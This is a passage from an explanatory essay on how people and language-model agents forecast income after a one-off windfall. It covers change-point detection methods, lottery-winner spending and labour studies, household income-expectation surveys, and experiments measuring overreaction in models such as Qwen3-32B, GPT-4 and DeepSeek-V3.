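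1. For each possible run length, forecast this week's income using only the weeks in that run, and work out how probable the actual figure was under that forecast.
2. Multiply the run length's probability by the result and by the chance that no change has occurred, and assign the product to a run one week longer.
3. Do the same with the chance that a change has occurred, and add up the products to get the weight of a run length of zero.
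4. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Forecast next week's income as the average of the forecasts from all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

The user has to supply the hazard, which is the chance of a change in each period. A constant hazard of 1 in 100 means that the shop's average changes about once every 100 weeks, and that the chance of a change is the same each week, however long ago the last one happened.

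With ordinary normal noise, this method makes the same mistake as the uncapped sum. A $1,100 week is so improbable under the old average that nearly all the probability moves to a run that has only just begun. The model has to include gifts as another explanation. Suppose that one week in 100 begins a lasting change, one week in 50 brings a one-off payment, and the amounts vary equally widely in both cases. After the $1,100 week, a one-off is twice as probable as a level shift, so the chance of a level shift is one in three. The forecast is

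1/3 × $1,100 + 2/3 × $100 = $433

If the next week also brings $1,100, the chance of a level shift rises above 99%, because the alternative requires two rare events in a row. If it brings $100, the forecast returns almost to where it started. This method needs one extra week, while the capped test needed two, but it depends on two frequencies that a new shop has no good way to know.

Adams and MacKay's method also learns at a variable speed. Early in a run it has few figures to use, so its forecast is uncertain and moves a lot with each new one, then settles as the run grows longer. The rule that Muth studied in 1960 gives the newest figure the same weight throughout. Adams and MacKay tried their method on measurements from a well, where the estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched the abrupt jumps in the average. They also applied it to daily returns on the Dow Jones index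 and to the dates of coal-mining disasters. They didn't compare its performance with any other method's, so these examples illustrate how it works more than they show how well it performs.

Their model treats each new regime as unrelated to the previous one. Markov-switching models, which the economist James Hamilton applied to business cycles in 1989, instead assume that a series moves back and forth among a few regimes, such as expansion and recession. The forecaster has to infer both the current regime and the switching probabilities from the data.

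Suppose the shop has quiet weeks that average $100 and busy weeks that average $1,100. A busy week has an 80% chance of leading to another, and a quiet week has a 2% chance of leading to a busy one. Busy spells then last five weeks on average. An agent that knows it is in a busy week can expect the next 50 weeks to include about 7.8 busy ones and bring in about $12,800 in total. This model suits a shop with recurring holiday seasons. But an agent that has seen only one jump can't estimate how long busy spells last, and the forecast depends heavily on that.

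### How people judge whether something has changed

Companies have both overreacted to apparent changes and missed real ones. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, recall that in the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to an X-ray-based manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to it, but the industry did not adopt it. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. Massey and Wu caution against reading much into such stories, and they ran three experiments in which they could calculate the right answer.

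In these experiments, University of Chicago students watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The draws began from an urn with mostly red balls and could switch once to an urn with mostly blue ones. The students knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw, so they had the information needed to apply Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu varied how informative each ball was by using mixes from 60/40 to 90/10, and how stable the process was by using switch probabilities from about 2% to 20% per draw.

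In the first experiment, 40 students estimated the probability of a switch after every draw. They typically raised their estimate by 8.4 percentage points after a blue ball, while the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 15.8. They fell short by 3.4 points where the process was most stable and the signals were noisiest, and by 11.5 points where the process was least stable and the signals were clearest.

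In another experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. The best strategy was to predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. This time the students reacted too much overall. They changed their predictions 16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the best strategy, and were right 64% of the time instead of 69%. Where the process was most stable and the signals noisiest, they first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11% on average. Where the process was least stable and the signals clearest, they waited until the chance was 90%.

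So whether people react too much or too little overall depends on the task. In both experiments, though, people leaned more towards overreaction in stable, noisy settings and more towards underreaction in unstable settings with clear signals. Massey and Wu attribute this to system neglect, meaning that people pay attention mainly to the signal and too little to the process that produced it. Random mistakes could have created a similar pattern, so Massey and Wu ran a further experiment with 32 students, using sequences for which Bayes' rule gave nearly the same answer in every condition. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 students showed it in most comparisons.

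Massey and Wu drew on earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished how striking evidence is from how reliable it is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but you don't know which side. Four heads in five flips feels more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the second result is slightly better evidence that the coin favours heads, because heads lead tails by four instead of three. Similarly, a $1,100 week is very striking, but without a record of who paid, it is weak evidence that demand has risen.

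*Demand forecasting behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) reports an experiment closer to the shop's problem. Participants forecast demand from a series with both temporary and permanent shocks, and the researchers varied the size of each. The formula for the best gain is the same as in permanent-income theory. *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repeat of the two most informative conditions with 274 students at two universities.

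| Condition | Best gain | Gain in the original (43 people per condition) | Gains in the two replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 and 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 and 0.79 |

Without permanent shocks, every surprise was noise that the participants should have ignored, but they added between 29% and 39% of it to their forecasts. When permanent shocks were large, they adjusted too little. Kremer and colleagues found that these errors reduced performance more in stable settings than in unstable ones. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) later gave the same task to language models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*.

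If the owner of a shop that has earned a stable $100 or so a week for months reacted to a gift with a gain of 0.39, the forecast for the next week would rise by $390, when it should not rise at all. But the gift is a jump of 33 standard deviations. The experiment had no jump that large, and people may treat something so extreme as a special case. Participants also forecast only the next period, so the experiment can't show how long they expected a surprise to last. The equation fitted to their forecasts in the stable condition also includes a pull back towards a fixed level, of 30% per period in the original and about 50% in the replications, so their overreaction was large at first but faded quickly.

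### Change detectors in learning agents

An agent that learns by trial and error has to notice when its past experience no longer applies. The simplest version of its task is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions, such as prices, and usually sees only the reward for the one it chose. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combined a bandit learner with the run-length method, so the learner could estimate how long the current pattern of rewards had lasted.

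Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, added a separate detector to an ordinary learner designed for conditions that don't change. The system periodically tries each action in a small fixed set. Without these forced trials, a learner that had settled on the best price might never try a different price that had since become better. The detector uses only the rewards from the forced trials. It splits the record at every possible date and compares the averages before and after. If the difference is too large to be chance, the system clears its records and restarts the learner.

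In simulations and tests on real data covering nine kinds of bandit problem, this system outperformed the best existing methods, including some given information about the changes in advance. Its mathematical guarantee applies only when changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart, and when noise rarely takes extreme values. A $1,000 gift to a shop that earns $100 a week violates that last condition. If the gift arrived during a forced trial, the system might discard everything it had learned about normal weeks.

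Forced trials could still be useful after a windfall. An agent that can't tell whether demand has risen could order a few extra units for a week or two and see whether they sell. That would cost little and give the agent information about demand that it can't get from its bank balance.

Starting afresh is less straightforward for an agent built on a language model. The model usually stays fixed while the agent runs, and the agent adapts through the records in its context window. In their survey of such agents, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) note that old records can mislead an agent after a change but become useful again if earlier conditions return. A shop's notes from the last holiday season, for example, may help during the next one, so deleting everything at each alarm would discard useful records. Run and Ding list as an open problem how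 these agents should account for change points when managing their records. They also argue that average reward is not enough to show whether an agent adapts, and that researchers should measure how well it recovers after a change.

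## What people do with windfalls

Lotteries come close to a controlled experiment on what people do with a windfall, because chance decides how much each winner gets. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the money from the effect of being thrifty or well paid. But winners know that the prize won't recur, so their spending reveals little about how well they forecast their income, though it may show how patient they are or how short of cash they were. To study forecasting, researchers have to ask people what they expect to earn and compare the answers with what they later earn.

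### How quickly winners spend

Norway has unusually detailed records of winners' finances, because it taxes wealth and residents had to report prizes above about $1,100. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021), in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, used these records to follow 23,728 households that won a prize exactly once between 1994 and 2006. They left out repeat winners, some of whom might consider prizes part of their regular income. They counted any income a household had not saved as spending, and compared the year of the win with earlier years.

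On average, households spent about 52% of the prize in the calendar year they won it, roughly another 20% the next year, and about 90% in total by the end of the fifth year after the win. The average winner was 50 years old. Under the annuity rule with no interest, someone with 30 years left to live would spend a thirtieth of the prize each year, or 20% over the same six calendar years.

The 52% estimate varies from 35% to 71% depending on how Fagereng and colleagues treated extreme cases. It also includes durable goods, which Friedman preferred to count as saving, although winners spent only about 3% of the prize money on cars and boats.

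People spent small prizes much faster than large ones. Those who won less than about $2,000 typically spent all of it within the year, while those who won more than $8,000 spent a little under half. Winners with more money in the bank or in shares spent less of the prize, as buffer-stock saving predicts. Winners over 63 spent about 15 cents less of each dollar than winners under 39. A household's income, education and total wealth made no clear difference once Fagereng and colleagues accounted for age, liquid assets and prize size.

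A shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation. Fagereng and colleagues built a life-cycle model in which households hold some of their wealth in forms that are costly to sell. The model reproduced the differences in spending between households but not the high average. Even winners with plenty of money in the bank spent more than it predicted. They may have been impatient or enjoyed spending money they hadn't worked for. Winners don't spend so quickly everywhere. In a Dutch lottery that Fagereng and colleagues mention, households won €12,500 and hardly changed their spending.

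### Working less and saving for later

Winners can also use a prize to work less. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) uses US tax records and reports of lottery winnings to compare people's earnings before and after a win. It checks the results against people who won in later years, in case earnings were changing for other reasons. In the 2023 version, households earned about $2.30 less per year for every extra $100 of wealth.

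Golosov and colleagues then estimated how much of the prize each household used in each year. One method assumes that people spread the money over the rest of their lives, and the other drops that assumption and uses the interest, dividends and other capital income that households reported. The two methods gave very similar results, so Golosov and colleagues concluded that American winners save most of a windfall for later, as the textbook theory predicts. For each dollar of the prize that a household used in a given year, it earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax and consumed 60 cents more. The 60 cents is a share of what the household used that year, so it isn't comparable to the 52% in Norway, which is a share of the whole prize.

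It is still hard to explain why American winners save most of the money while Norwegian winners spend half of it within the year. The Norwegian prizes averaged only about $9,200, and people spend small prizes faster, but winners spent even the largest Norwegian prizes quickly. The two teams also measured spending differently.

Swedish lottery winners also worked less, but Golosov and colleagues note that the effect was noticeably smaller than in the United States. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that a prize led to a modest, immediate and lasting drop in earnings. Their sample included about 200,000 people in three lotteries, who won about $650 million in total. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, so Cesarini and colleagues compared winners only with others who had the same chances. One such group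 was 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in the same draw in December 1990, where only luck determined the size of each person's prize.

Lottery winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A $140,000 prize reduced them by about 5.5% of average annual earnings. One lottery also allowed a test of self-control, because it paid some winners a lump sum and others monthly payments for 10 to 50 years. If people found it hard to resist cash in hand and couldn't borrow against future payments, the lump sum should have had a larger immediate effect on earnings. Both groups reduced their earnings by similar amounts for the same total value, which suggests that they planned around the total. The comparison covers only work, so the groups may still have differed in how quickly they spent the money.

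An older study is closer to the problem of mistaking temporary income for lasting income. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. The sample included 237 winners of large prizes, paid in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, and 259 winners of small one-time prizes. Large-prize winners could easily have come to think of the yearly cheque as a salary, even though many could expect to live longer than the payments would last.

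Each extra dollar of yearly prize money reduced earnings by about 11 cents. About ten years into the payments, winners had saved around 16% of what they had received so far. Imbens and colleagues compared this with a life-cycle model. Suppose a winner has 30 years left to live, and that the interest rate and the rate at which the winner discounts the future are both 10%. The share of each payment that the winner can afford to use is the value of 20 yearly payments divided by the value of 30:

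(1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1²⁰) ÷ (1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1³⁰) = 8.51 ÷ 9.43 = 0.90

The winner should therefore save about 10% of each payment. With interest, those savings grow to about 15% of the total received after ten years, close to the observed 16%. But the agreement depends on the interest rate, and at 5% the winner should have saved about 23%. Fewer than half of the people surveyed replied, and winners of larger prizes were less likely to reply, so the sample may overrepresent some kinds of winner.

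### Whether most winners go broke

The studies in Norway, Sweden and the United States lend little support to the popular claim that about 70% of lottery winners go broke, although none of them set out to count bankruptcies.

The Norwegian winners had spent 90% of the money within five years, but that doesn't support the claim that winners go broke. The average prize was well under half of a year's after-tax income, and winners' spending returned to roughly its old level afterwards. A household that spends a $9,000 prize and then lives on its salary again is no worse off than before it won.

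In Sweden, lottery winners were still earning less from work ten years after winning. If most of them had lost the money, many would presumably have gone back to working as much as before. Cesarini and colleagues concluded that winners "do not squander their wealth". But an average can hide a minority who ruin themselves. To measure that risk, researchers would have to compare bankruptcies among winners of large and small prizes, and follow them long enough to include people whose bankruptcy the money only delayed.

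The winners most likely to go broke are probably those who take on lasting costs, such as a large mortgage. In Norway, winners on average instead paid off some of their debt in the year they won.

### Payments that people can see coming

People expect many large payments well in advance, unlike lottery prizes. Under permanent-income theory, the arrival of an expected payment shouldn't change their spending. In 2008 the US government sent households pre-announced tax rebates of $300 to $600 per adult. Fagereng and colleagues report estimates that households spent between 50% and 90% of the money within three months of receiving it. These households knew the money was coming, so a bad forecast is an unlikely explanation. Many may have been unable to borrow or found it easier to wait for the money than to plan around it.

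An income record can be misleading on its own, as two kinds of payment show. Bodkin (1959), cited by Imbens and colleagues, studied one-time payments that the US government made to some servicemen after the Second World War. Kueng (2018), cited by Fagereng and colleagues, studied the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents every year. In a single year's accounts, either would appear as one large payment among many ordinary weeks. A household that receives $1,000 from Alaska's fund every year can reasonably treat it as about $19 a week of permanent income, but a serviceman who received $1,000 once should have counted only what he could earn or draw from it over his lifetime.

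### How households forecast their own income

People can often tell lasting changes in their income from temporary ones. Carlsson and colleagues split changes in the incomes of single Swedes into permanent and transitory parts, using each person's income in earlier and later years. On average, people spent about 50% of a transitory gain within a year. The tenth with the least cash relative to their permanent income spent 70%, and the tenth with the most spent 30%. A permanent 1% rise in income raised spending by about 1%, however much cash people had.

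The Swedes couldn't see their future tax records, so they presumably relied on other information, such as whether extra pay came from a promotion or from a few weeks of overtime. But people can recognise that a change will last and still misjudge how long.

Rozsypal and Schlafmann (2023) tested this directly in *Overpersistence Bias in Individual Income Expectations and Its Aggregate Implications*, using the Michigan Surveys of Consumers. The surveys interview about 500 American households each month and ask by what percentage they expect their income to change over the next 12 months. About a third of the households answer the same questions again six months later, so Rozsypal and Schlafmann could compare their reported incomes with their earlier forecasts.

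The forecast and reporting periods don't fully match, because households forecast the next 12 months but report their income for the previous calendar year. Rozsypal and Schlafmann filled the gaps by estimating income growth from similar households, which gave them 58,369 observations. They repeated the analysis on 2,805 households first interviewed in July, using only the income those households reported, and found the same pattern.

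High earners expected too much income growth and low earners too little. The table shows the average forecast minus actual growth, in percentage points, holding other characteristics such as age and education constant. It also includes the errors from a simple model that Rozsypal and Schlafmann fitted to the data.

| Income group | Average error | Error in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −7.2 | −6.9 |
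| Second fifth | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Middle fifth | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Highest fifth | +1.6 | +2.1 |

In the model, the logarithm of income has a persistent part and a transitory part, and the persistent part fades slowly:

persistent part this quarter = ρ × persistent part last quarter + new shock

Rozsypal and Schlafmann took the true value of ρ, 0.9774 per quarter, from earlier research. Their model fits households' forecasts best if households believe ρ is 0.9831. With that belief, high earners expect to stay further above average than they will, and low earners further below. Fitting the forecasts also requires households at every income level to be somewhat too pessimistic about the economy, which explains why the middle group's error is negative.

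The small gap between 0.9774 and 0.9831 compounds over time. After ten years, about 40% of an income advantage remains, while households expect 51% to remain. Suppose the shop's extra $1,000 came from a rise in demand that fades at the true rate each week. It would bring in about $29,500 more over the next 50 weeks. An owner who made the households' mistake would expect about $33,400, which is 13% too high, and one who thought the rise would never fade would expect $50,000.

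The survey is an imperfect test of overextrapolation, because mistakes in reported income could produce some of the same pattern. A household that overstates its income in the first interview moves up the ranking, and when it later reports the correct figure, its income seems to have fallen in a way it didn't predict. Rozsypal and Schlafmann considered several other explanations and found none that fully fitted the data, but they don't claim that theirs is the only possible one. They also note that another team found a similar pattern using a different method and different data.

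More importantly for windfalls, the households in their model misjudge only the persistent part of income. They know which part is transitory and expect none of it to continue. The survey is therefore evidence that people overestimate how long a good salary or a good year's trade will last, but not that they expect another gift when they know the first was a gift.

Rozsypal and Schlafmann contrast this error with another known as diagnostic expectations, in which people overreact only to the latest news:

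forecast = sound forecast + θ × latest change in the sound forecast

θ measures the strength of the overreaction. Suppose a sound forecast for the shop rises from $100 to $195 after the $1,100 week. With θ = 1, the owner adds the $95 rise a second time and forecasts $290. If the next week brings $100, the sound forecast falls by $9 to $186, and the owner subtracts another $9 and forecasts $177, so the excess is gone within a week. An owner who overestimates persistence would keep forecasting too much for as long as any of the gain remained. To tell these two errors apart, researchers need forecasts from several weeks after the surprise as well as one from just after it.

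### Why spending can hide a bad forecast

Rozsypal and Schlafmann also modelled how households with biased forecasts save and borrow. In the model, high earners with biased forecasts held much the same savings as high earners with correct ones. They were too optimistic about their own income and too pessimistic about the economy, and the two errors roughly cancelled out, so their savings alone would not have revealed the bias.

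Low earners were too pessimistic on both counts, so they were reluctant to borrow even when they could. A researcher who assumed their forecasts were correct would probably have blamed a strict borrowing limit for how little they borrowed. In Norway, a researcher could make the opposite mistake and attribute winners' quick spending to overconfidence about future income, even though the winners had no reason to expect another prize.

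### Which findings apply to an AI agent

Much of what lottery winners do depends on human circumstances. An agent running a shop has no reason to reduce its hours after a gift, and it doesn't grow old or save for children. The Norwegian estimate of 52% therefore can't be used to predict how much of a windfall an agent will spend. The effect of having little cash is more likely to carry over to agents, since they may also be unable to borrow.

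Overestimating persistence means misjudging how a series behaves, which any forecaster could do, including a language model. But the estimate of how large the households' error is comes from people forecasting their own pay, often after years of earning it. A new agent with a few weeks of sales might do far worse, or it might do better if people rely on impressions and it calculates persistence from its records.

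The Swedish comparison between lump sums and monthly payments would be easy to repeat with agents. Researchers could give one copy of the shop's agent $1,000 at once, promise another copy $20 a week for 50 weeks, and tell both exactly what they would receive. At zero interest, both can afford to spend an extra $20 a week. The first should still forecast $100 a week in new income, and the second $120 until the payments end. If the first copy forecasts $1,100 a week, it is projecting its latest weekly income forward even though it was told the money was a gift.

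## How language models forecast a series after a jump

Several teams have tested whether language models overextrapolate, using forecasting tasks that researchers first gave to people. Most of the models overreacted to the latest figure in at least one task, but the size of the error varied widely by model and question. Some models erred more in the other direction, reacting too little to changes that lasted.

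### A series with a known persistence

Two of the teams borrowed an experiment from *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023). In the main version, 207 people recruited online each saw a graph of 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds. In each round they forecast the next two values, and then the next value appeared. Every series followed the same rule:

next value = ρ × latest value + shock

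The shocks averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 20. Each person worked with one of six levels of persistence (ρ), from 0 to 1. The best forecast is always zero when ρ is 0, and it equals the latest value when ρ is 1.

The participants knew only that the process was stable and random, but they had enough data to forecast well. A simple regression on the past values gave almost the same forecasts as knowing ρ exactly.

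Their overreaction is easiest to see in their perceived persistence, which is the slope ρ̂ of a line relating forecasts to the latest value:

forecast = constant + ρ̂ × latest value

In a 2021 draft of *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi and colleagues report that people's perceived persistence was about 0.45 when the true figure was 0, 0.85 when it was 0.6, and close to 1 when it was 1. People therefore overreacted most when shocks vanished immediately. A shop owner who made the same mistake would forecast $550 after the $1,100 week, instead of the correct $100.

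The second measure uses the fact that participants forecast each value twice, first from two steps away and then from one. It relates the error in the later forecast to the revision between the two:

actual value − later forecast = *a* + *b* × (later forecast − earlier forecast)

A negative *b* is the usual sign of overreaction. If *b* is −0.4, the constant *a* is zero, and the owner raises a forecast by $100, actual income will on average fall $40 short of the new forecast.

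Economists often use *b* because they can calculate it from surveys without knowing the true process. But *Overreaction and Working Memory*, a 2020 version of Afrouzi and colleagues' paper, calls it inadequate for measuring bias, partly because random errors in the forecasts can make it negative. Suppose ρ is 0 and a forecaster ignores the series and picks numbers at random. When the later number happens to be high, the revision is upward and the forecast is too high. If both forecasts have a variance of *V*, the error and the revision have a covariance of −*V*, and the revision has a variance of 2*V*. This makes *b* −0.5, which would suggest strong overreaction even though the forecaster ignored the data.

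### One week ahead and fifty weeks ahead

People overreacted even more when they forecast five or ten steps ahead. This matters for a shop because two owners can make the same forecast for next week and very different ones for the year.

Suppose the extra $1,000 was a gift and both owners expect $450 of it to recur next week. The first owner overestimates persistence and thinks that 45% of any extra income carries over from each week to the next. That owner expects only $18 extra in the fifth week and about $820 over 50 weeks. The second owner overestimates the shop's average income, thinking it has risen by $450, and so expects $450 extra every week, or $22,500 over the same 50 weeks.

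The participants behaved more like the second owner. If they had only misjudged persistence, their overreaction would have faded at longer horizons, but it didn't. Rozsypal and Schlafmann's model of American households relies on misjudged persistence, but those households were forecasting their own pay over a year, which is a different task.

An agent about to sign a 50-week contract needs a long-range forecast. Testing only the next value can't distinguish a small mistake of the first kind from a large mistake of the second.

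### Forecasts by Qwen3-32B

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the experiment on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 Alibaba model that anyone can download. They listed the 40 past values as numbers instead of drawing a graph, and asked the model how much the series would change over the next one and two steps. They collected 1,248 pairs of forecasts at each level of persistence. The results below are from before they retrained the model.

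The last three columns give standard deviations. Those for the series and the best forecasts follow from the formula for the series.

| True persistence | *b* | Series | Best forecasts | Qwen's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
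| 1 | −0.260 | no fixed value | no fixed value | 164.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model, like people, overreacts at every level of persistence, and most when shocks vanish at once. The column for *b* is weak evidence for this on its own. At a persistence of 0, random forecasts with the same spread as Qwen's at each horizon would have a *b* of about −0.44, almost the same as Qwen's.

The spread of the forecasts is more convincing evidence. At a persistence of 0, the model should have forecast zero every time, but its forecasts varied nearly as much as the series, so its mean squared error was almost twice that of always forecasting zero. At a persistence of 0.8, its forecasts varied only about 30% more than they should have. Regardless of what *b* measures, then, the model's forecasts were furthest from the best ones where shocks vanish at once.

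Qwen's forecasts varied about as much as the series at every ρ from 0 to 0.8, as they would if it repeated the latest value. But always repeating the latest value gives a *b* of −(1 − ρ) ÷ 2, which is zero when ρ is 1. Qwen's *b* was −0.26 there, so it must have predicted further changes when none were predictable. It may have been extending recent trends, but random errors with a standard deviation of about 15 would have produced the same *b*.

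### Forecasts of stock returns

Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on real data. They gave it 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500 index, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The test covered 2016 to 2024 and produced 51,724 forecasts.

The model treated part of the latest month's gain as lasting, which the actual returns did not support. In its forecasts, the latest month's return had a weight of 0.394, the month before it 0.111, and the one before that 0.035. If one stock had risen by 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, and their histories were otherwise the same, the model forecast a return nearly 4 points higher for the next month. Such a stock actually returned about half a point less, though this reversal was barely distinguishable from zero.

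Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on invented financial data and argue that language models are usually closer to rational than people are. They measured extrapolation with this formula:

forecast return = average return + θ × (latest return − average return)

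When Yee and Koh told the language models to act as analytical, rational investors, θ was 0.44, compared with a benchmark of 0.60 for people. But they generated their prices with a standard model in which past returns don't help to predict future ones. If the forecasting task used those prices, the correct θ was 0, and the language models overreacted substantially, though less than people. Their θ of 0.44 is also close to the weight of 0.394 in Qwen's forecasts, so the two studies disagree more about what to compare the models with than about how the models behave.

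### Larger models, charts and longer horizons

Some models have passed the simplest version of the test. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues with six models that can read images. They used 100 simulated series at each level of persistence. For each series, they showed each model a chart of 40 past values and collected five rounds of forecasts. Each model had access to its earlier answers.

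In one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true persistence at every level. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, overestimated persistence, especially when it was low.

Bini and colleagues link this difference to model size. That is plausible for Claude and Gemini but less certain for GPT-4o. Their summary of the models gives no parameter count for GPT-4o, which scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4, so a later release didn't guarantee a better forecast.

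Five steps ahead, the three large models also overestimated persistence, again most when it was low. This could be serious for an agent planning a year of spending, but Bini and colleagues' method makes small errors look large. They calculated perceived persistence by estimating the slope between the latest value and the forecast five steps ahead, then taking its fifth root, because a shock with persistence ρ shrinks to ρ⁵ after five steps. Suppose the true persistence is 0 and a model adds 1% of the latest value to all its forecasts. One step ahead, its perceived persistence is 0.01, which looks rational. Five steps ahead, it is the fifth root of 0.01, or 0.40. For the shop, that error would add $10 to each weekly forecast after the $1,000 gift. A perceived persistence of 0.85 would be far more worrying, because the slope would be 0.44 and the model would add $440 to its forecast for the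 fifth week.

Bini and colleagues also told the three large models that the series followed the rule above, with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1, but didn't reveal its value. The models' one-step forecasts became more biased. Afrouzi and colleagues had given the same information to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found no discernible effect. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information can interfere with a model's forecasting. Alternatively, mentioning a range from 0 to 1 may have led the models to assume some persistence where there was none.

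It isn't clear why Qwen3-32B did so much worse than the three large models at forecasting one step ahead. Qwen read numbers, while the others read charts. Qwen also had to forecast changes, and Gao and colleagues relied on *b* where Bini and colleagues used perceived persistence. An agent running a shop would normally read its sales as numbers, so Qwen's task was closer to real use in that respect.

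### Stable and unstable demand

A forecaster can also err by ignoring a lasting change. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 language models for both mistakes, using the demand-forecasting task that Kremer and colleagues devised for people. All 11 overreacted in the stable condition, which has no permanent shocks, and underreacted in the unstable one. Massey and Wu attribute this pattern in people to system neglect.

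The amounts varied widely, as the gains that Zhang and colleagues report for four of the models show.

| Forecaster | Gain with no permanent shocks | Gain with large permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models react less than people, whose gains they put at 0.59 and 0.89. But those figures are well above the ones Katok and Hyndman report for the same task, perhaps because of the equation used to estimate them. Llama reacted about as much as people did in both conditions if Katok and Hyndman's figures are used instead.

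GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 made their larger errors in the unstable condition, where lasting changes are common. After a one-off gift of $1,000, a shop's agent that updated its forecasts as DeepSeek did would raise its weekly forecast by about $150, when it should not raise it at all. After a lasting rise of $1,000 a week in an unstable market, it would raise its forecast by only about $260 in the first week, when it should add $940. It would take eight weeks to close 90% of the gap and might run short of stock in the meantime. Warning this agent against overreacting to good news could make its forecasts worse, because it already reacts too little to lasting gains.

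GPT-4's results also differ between tasks, so a good score in one format is weak evidence of a good score in another. It made nearly rational one-step forecasts from the charts, but in the demand task it added 16% of each surprise to its forecast when it should have added none.

### Forecasts by simulated households and companies

The tests so far used bare series of numbers, demand figures or stock returns. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) came closer to the question an agent faces by asking models to forecast their own income. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to act either as a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or as the chief executive of a company. Each model started with an expected growth rate of 3% for its income or profit. It then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or company and one about the national economy, each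 either +5% or −5%. Wang and Liu ran each combination of model, role and news 30 times, which produced 720 forecasts.

Wang and Liu analysed the answers with what they call a behavioural Kalman filter:

new forecast = *w*₁ × old forecast + *w*₂ × own news + *w*₃ × national news + *w*₄ × own news × national news

In the benchmark for a rational forecaster, the first three weights add up to 1 and *w*₄ is 0. The new forecast is then an average of the old forecast and the news, so it must lie between them. After two pieces of good news, it should be between 3% and 5%.

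| Model and role | Forecast after good news | Forecast after bad news | Sum of the first three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, household | 7.0% | −5.0% | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o, chief executive | 7.8% | −5.1% | 1.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, household | 9.3% | −6.1% | 2.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chief executive | 7.7% | −5.4% | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3, household | 4.8% | −3.1% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chief executive | 8.0% | −2.5% | 1.95 |

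Only DeepSeek-V3 in the household role stayed within the range after good news. In every row, the models gave more weight to news about their own income or company than to national news, which is reasonable when the task is to forecast that income. The fourth weight was close to zero throughout.

The apparent strong overreaction in these results may come from how the models interpreted the question. In the role of chief executive, DeepSeek-V3 answered exactly 8% in all 30 trials with good news, which is the sum of 3 and 5. That answer is sensible if the model interpreted "+5%" as growth five points higher than expected. The news also gave no indication of whether the extra income would last, so the experiment can't show whether a model mistakes a one-off gain for a lasting one.

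Wang and Liu also conclude that the models give too little weight to their old forecast. Their data can't establish this, because the old forecast was 3% in every trial. The weight on it, *w*₁, is therefore just the average answer divided by 3. GPT-4o's average answer in the household role was 1.4%, which gives the reported weight of 0.48. The average was low because GPT-4o raised its forecast by 4 points after good news but cut it by 8 after bad news. All the other combinations of model and role also reacted more to bad news. If an agent running a shop reacts the same way, it may overreact less to a windfall than to an unusually poor week.

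### Newer models and larger jumps

The newest models in these results, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025. GPT-4 is from 2023, and most of the others are from 2024. Agents now run on much more capable models.

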